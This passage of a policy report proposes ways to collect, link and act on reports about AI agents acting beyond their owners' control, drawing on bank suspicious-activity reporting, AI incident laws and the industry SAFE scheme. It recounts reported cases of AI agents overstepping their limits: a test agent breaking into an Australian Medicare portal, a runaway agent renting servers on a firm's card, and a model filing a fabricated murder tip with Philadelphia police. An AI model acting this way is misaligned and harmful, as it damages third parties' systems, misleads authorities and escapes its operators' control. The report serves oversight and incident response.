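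Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose an exchange through which model developers, cloud platforms and other suppliers would pool signals about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, along with a standard format for alerts. The proposal is aimed at attackers, but a developer could also use the exchange to ask about a single rented server. This use would need strict limits, because a system that let any developer ask who rents any server would be useful to stalkers and competitors. The exchange could report only whether the developer's and cloud provider's records conflict, without sharing customers' names.

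Egan and Heim cite a statement by the US competition authorities that well-designed sharing of information about cybersecurity threats is unlikely to break competition law. That might cover reports about an agent that has taken over a server, but perhaps not about one that orders odd errands. Legal permission is only part of the problem, since banks are allowed to share suspicions but seldom report jointly. Cloud providers and developers would probably use an exchange more if their software could send and answer routine questions automatically, with a person involved only when the records didn't match.

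## Who receives the reports and what they do with them

Companies that exchange information could discover that a developer's records conflict with a cloud provider's, but someone would still have to decide whether to contact the design firm, call the police or do nothing. An intake body, which receives, sorts and acts on reports, would make that decision. American banks send their reports to FinCEN. There is no agreed place to send reports on AI-directed work, though several existing systems could take them.

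### The jobs of an intake body

Suppose the design firm's runaway agent leaves three traces in one afternoon. The firm tells a cloud provider that it never opened the account charged to its card. A job platform can't reach the owner of an order to collect a parcel. The courier who took that order sends in a tip, because the client dodged a simple question. An intake body would have five jobs:

1. Receive the reports, record the time of each, and tell the reporters which records to keep.
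2. Sort them, separating activity still under way from activity that has ended.
3. Link them. The same card paid for the server and the parcel, and the courier's task number matches the platform's order.
4. Act or pass them on. Here someone should phone the firm. If the evidence pointed to a criminal, the file would go to the police and nobody would phone the suspect.
5. Tell the reporters what was useful, so that the next reports are better.

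Linking reports is the job that existing rules neglect most. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the AI rules of the European Union and 19 countries, leaving out the United States and China. Every reporting duty it identifies requires one company or public body to report on what it controls. None of the rules creates a body to combine the reports, so nobody would be responsible for noticing that the same failure had appeared in several companies' models.

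An intake body also needs to accept reports from people with no duty to report. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* points out that when someone runs an agent on their own computer, no company in between can monitor it. Only the people and agents that deal with it can report what it did.

American firms file 4.8 million SARs a year. Spending ten minutes reading each one would take 800,000 hours, or the full working time of about 440 staff. Ten minutes is a modest assumption, half the time FinCEN allows a bank to decide whether a case warrants a report. The American system avoids most of this work by storing the reports for investigators to search. That suits fraud cases that take years, but a search months later would be too late to help with an AI agent that finishes its work the same day.

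Software could pick out the urgent reports if the form asked whether the activity is continuing. If 1 percent of 4.8 million reports were urgent, reading them would take 8,000 hours a year. Keeping one person on duty day and night takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five full-time staff, so a small team could cover the urgent queue on an average day. The team would need help if hundreds of reports arrived at once, which a single escaped agent might cause.

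### Adding AI to the banks' system

The easiest way to collect the reports is through the existing SAR system. In 2024 FinCEN asked financial firms to include a set search term in any SAR about fraud using deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, voices or videos made with AI. The term lets investigators retrieve those reports together. FinCEN could issue a similar alert about AI agents without a new law, and banks already have a form for filing SARs and a safe harbour from liability when they do.

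Israel's money-laundering authority tells firms to file a report when suspicion arises through the use of generative AI or deepfakes, either in the firm's own dealings or in a customer's conduct, according to Schwab and colleagues. They point out that this changes what triggers a report and also keeps the AI cases easy to find.

Neither approach changes who files reports. A search term would help investigators study criminals who use agents to move money, because banks see those transfers. But a job platform isn't a financial institution, and the design firm's agent was renting a server for $2 an hour, far below the $5,000 at which a bank must report. A SAR about the agent would also go into a confidential database built for criminal investigators, but the useful response would be to call the firm.

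### Using the laws on AI incidents

Several laws now require AI companies to report incidents. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European AI Office "without undue delay". Article 73 sets graduated deadlines for other providers, with fines for missing them. California's SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents" involving models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. New York's RAISE Act, which also applies to developers of the largest models, takes effect in January 2027.

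These laws specify who receives reports and are legally binding, but much of what this report calls AI-directed work falls outside them. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that most of the AI Act's duties apply only to systems classed as high-risk, which agents are not necessarily. Duties placed on model developers don't cover job platforms, and a courier collecting an odd parcel does not count as a serious incident unless the parcel causes harm.

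Other countries have sent AI reports through channels built for other purposes, such as reporting data breaches, cyberattacks or financial crime. Schwab and colleagues found that these channels usually keep their original criteria for what must be reported. If an AI system causes serious harm without a personal data breach, a service outage or a suspicious transaction, there may be no duty to report it. The design firm's agent leaked no personal data, interrupted no service and paid for the server with a valid card, so its actions might not have required a report through any of the three channels.

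Borrowing has advantages, as Schwab and colleagues acknowledge. The regulator already supervises the firms, and the firms know where to send reports. A bank that ignores its regulator's guidance can expect questions at the next meeting, even if the guidance isn't law. Some older regimes also require more than any AI rule in the study. Financial regulators require firms to group related incidents and look for a common cause.

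Rules written for AI can be just as incomplete. Schwab and colleagues checked each reporting rule for four parts: a recipient, a triggering event, a deadline and a consequence for not reporting. Of the 27 rules they found that impose or recommend reporting, 19 state no consequence. Only three state both a deadline and a consequence, two from the EU and one that covers Brazil's courts. The study is a working paper that examined the wording of the rules, not how they worked in real incidents. Companies may report more or less than the rules require, depending on how cautious they are.

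None of the rules requires anyone to report a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but didn't. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, the developer first judges whether a near miss has seriously undermined its case that the model is safe. South Korea's guidance for financial firms is also voluntary but broader. A firm should report when it believes that an incident threatening the financial system may occur, which is close to a bank's standard of suspicion.

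### Building a new channel

A new body could decide for itself what triggers a report and accept reports from anyone. A small working example is FLARE-AI, which lets any person report a flaw or incident in any general-purpose AI system and is meant to send each report to everybody who needs it. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) explain in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that reporters usually tell only one company about a flaw that affects many companies. At launch, their system delivered reports only to a few organisations that had agreed to receive them, and it cannot make anybody reply.

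| Home for the reports | Who would file | What triggers a report | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAR system with a new search term | Banks and other financial firms | Suspicion about money | Platforms, cloud companies and developers stay outside |
| Laws on AI incidents | Mostly AI developers | Serious harm or a critical incident | Too late for a suspicious task that has not yet caused harm |
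| New body | Anyone the law names, plus volunteers | Whatever the law chooses | No staff, powers or working relationships at the start |

The best of these options seems to be a new body that receives and links reports and leaves most enforcement to existing agencies. It could send suspected fraud to FinCEN and serious incidents to whichever AI regulator has authority, so a courier wouldn't have to know which law applied. It would still need a statute to require reports, protect the people who make them, and keep agencies from ignoring what it sends.

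### What SAFE would collect

The most detailed design for a new channel is the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), the companies' scheme modelled on aviation. Participants in the Open Secure AI Alliance published a draft for comment on 4 August 2026, according to the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026). Axios counted more than 120 organisations in the alliance, including Nvidia, Cisco and the security firm CrowdStrike.

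SAFE members would report an incident if an AI system got into somebody else's system without permission, exposed confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected that the probing was unauthorised. They would also report certain near misses. Honest mistakes would still have to be reported. Under the draft, an agent's belief that it was attacking a simulation "does not remove the duty to report it".

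Members would have to keep the evidence, including the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, the tools it used, and its permissions and login details. The deadlines are:

- as soon as possible for warning the organisations affected, and 72 hours for telling customers of a credible exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive;
- four business days for a first, confidential report to SAFE;
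- 30 days for a preliminary public report, where one is appropriate;
- 90 days for an update on repairs.

SAFE would then look for recurring failures and recommend common controls. Banks seldom get such feedback, though it would go to the whole industry, and an individual reporter might learn little about its own report.

The draft covers escaped agents well but handles agents used by criminals badly. If a fraudster used an agent to pay couriers, there would be no break-in or data exposure, so SAFE would have no incident to record. The draft lists AI developers, cloud providers, researchers and operators of critical infrastructure among the groups that should join. It doesn't name job platforms, though "other groups" might include them. Government agencies could join as observers but would have no control.

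### Learning from incidents and catching suspects

SAFE is mainly for learning, while the SAR system is for catching suspects. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), slides from a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency, makes a similar distinction. It describes information sharing as a continuing exchange in several directions for "collective learning and prevention", and incident reporting as a formal notice to a government authority.

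Learning from accidents and catching wrongdoers call for opposite rules on most of what matters to a reporter. Someone trying to learn from an accident wants a frank account of what went wrong and can do without the names a detective would want. Publishing a report within 30 days helps other companies fix the same fault, but it would warn a suspect who was still at work. Aviation separates the two jobs. NASA collects the safety reports and removes identifying details, but it doesn't regulate airlines. The regulator gives people who report their own unintended violations some protection from penalties. Crash investigators work separately and use the flight recorder.

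SAFE's backers combine parts of both. Members would hand over something like a flight recording, which might expose their own negligence, yet the draft includes no safe harbour. The alliance expects companies to take part anyway because security teams are used to sharing information about threats. An executive at Nvidia, one of its sponsors, told Axios there had been "very little pushback", but this was before any member had submitted an embarrassing report. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that confidential reporting would reduce companies' fear for their reputations, but expects that accountability will require some government involvement.

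An intake body could keep the purposes apart by sorting each report before deciding who may read it. Reports of lost control would go to analysts who publish lessons without names, and the company would have limited protection if it reported promptly and hid nothing. Reports of suspected crime would stay secret and go to investigators. The hard cases are reports from companies that have themselves broken the law. Full protection would let a reckless company escape punishment by filing a report, but without any protection its lawyers would advise it not to report. A reasonable compromise is to bar the report itself as evidence but let investigators prove the same facts from other records.

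### Eighty-eight days in Australia

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending for an internal test broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the incident from documents the government gave to parliament. The agent found a way to make the server carry out its instructions. It read parts of some program files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

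| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in until OpenAI had recorded it | 19 June to 12 August, at the latest | 54 days |
| OpenAI's record until its email to the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 days |
| Email until the agency's security team looked at it | 10 to 11 September | 35 and a half hours |
| Security team's first look until the portal went offline | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |

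The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email. The agency's security team had rated its impact "low", which may have been a fair judgement about the data. But the scale was built for ordinary hacking and had no way to record that an AI agent's involvement made the event unusual, which is an example of the borrowed-channel problem.

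A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. If SAFE's four business days had run from 12 August, OpenAI's first report would have been due on 18 August, about three weeks before it wrote to the agency. But OpenAI had failed to notice the break-in for the 54 days before 12 August, and a duty to report would not have shortened that period unless somebody also had a duty to look for break-ins. OpenAI found this one through a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs.

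OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Australian agency then spent four days validating the same facts. An early warning marked as unconfirmed would have let OpenAI and the agency do this work at the same time. Until the portal went offline, the hole in the server stayed open to anyone else who found it.

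Delaying publication is easier to defend than delaying notice to the owner of the damaged system, because a public notice can show attackers where to look. OpenAI's reporting framework puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track", according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The risk of alerting attackers does not justify keeping the news from the owner, who has to make the repair.

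OpenAI also sent the warning to the wrong place, a public mailbox that staff checked once a day and that, according to Australia's minister for the public service, attracts hoaxes. An intake body needs a separate, staffed line for companies whose identity it has already confirmed, and a list of whom to tell next. Otherwise, even if a company has to report within an hour, a day and a half could pass before anyone reads the message.

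### Deadlines and the power to stop an agent

The agent got into the portal between about four and five in the morning, and no deadline for a written report could have stopped it. If the activity is still under way, the duty should be to stop the agent and warn anyone affected at once, then file the report afterwards. If the activity has ended, reasonable limits would be 24 hours for warning the affected organisation and four business days for sending a fuller report to the intake body.

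The reporting deadline should run from when a company has reason to think its agent has entered someone else's system. If it ran only from when the company had confirmed everything, a slow investigation would extend it. Companies shouldn't be punished for early warnings that turn out to be wrong. Job platforms need a different time limit for suspicious orders because they have to check with the owner first. An hour or two might be enough for a parcel collection due that afternoon.

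Several parties can halt an agent, and most need no new powers to do so. The company running the agent can end the run, as the UK's AI Security Institute did within an hour of noticing its own agents' behaviour. A cloud provider can suspend the server, a developer can refuse the account's requests, and a platform can freeze its open tasks. The target's owner can disconnect it, as Australia did. But each of them controls only one route, so an agent that has copied itself elsewhere carries on after a provider suspends the server.

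Governments are in a weaker position. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that existing oversight doesn't give regulators suitable tools to step in while an agent is acting, and that the EU could be slow to respond because it splits enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office. Among the AI testing bodies that Schwab and colleagues studied, only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

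Legislators could give the intake body a narrow, much shorter version of the British pause. It could order named companies to suspend one account, server or set of tasks while it tried to reach the owner. It should need supporting evidence from the company's own records, so that a stranger's report alone could not stop a hospital's scheduling software. The suspension should lapse after a day unless a court extends it, and should end immediately if the owner confirms that they ordered the work. Some honest firms would still lose an afternoon's work, so the law should provide compensation when the intake body had no good reason to act.

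### A false tip about a murder

In October 2026 several news outlets reported that an AI agent had sent a false murder tip to the police in Philadelphia. The agent, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, was carrying out an automated test in which it invented example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then performed them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). One of the pages was a police site about unsolved murders.

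In a false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia murder, an Anthropic AI model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene at about the right time. The model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but didn't rule out sending forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Nobody had asked for a false tip, and the model wasn't trying to frame anyone in particular.

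Spam filters caught the false homicide tip, and it never reached an investigator. A person would have reviewed it first in any case, according to the police statement quoted in Engadget's *An Anthropic model submitted a false homicide tip to Philadelphia police*. The State Department also received 20 incomplete visa applications from an Anthropic agent and processed none of them, according to *Rogue Anthropic AI agent files fabricated homicide tip with US police* (2026), which relays a BBC report.

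Officials didn't explain why the filter had caught the model's vague tip, and it may also stop vague messages from frightened witnesses. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it arrived. Anthropic had taken 72 days to find it and nine more to tell the police. If the model had written something more specific, a detective might have spent part of the summer investigating it.

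Deliberate flooding would be harder to handle. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that attackers could send false reports to distract the authorities from real incidents. If an agent can write a false report for one cent, 10,000 of them cost $100. Reading them at ten minutes each would occupy one person for most of a working year.

Requiring proof of identity would stop much of this, but it would also deter the workers who most need to stay anonymous. The intake body could instead keep separate queues for reports from registered companies, tips with a task number that the platform can confirm, and anonymous messages. A flood of anonymous messages would then delay only other anonymous messages. When the intake body checks the reports it has set aside, it should also check the spam folder.
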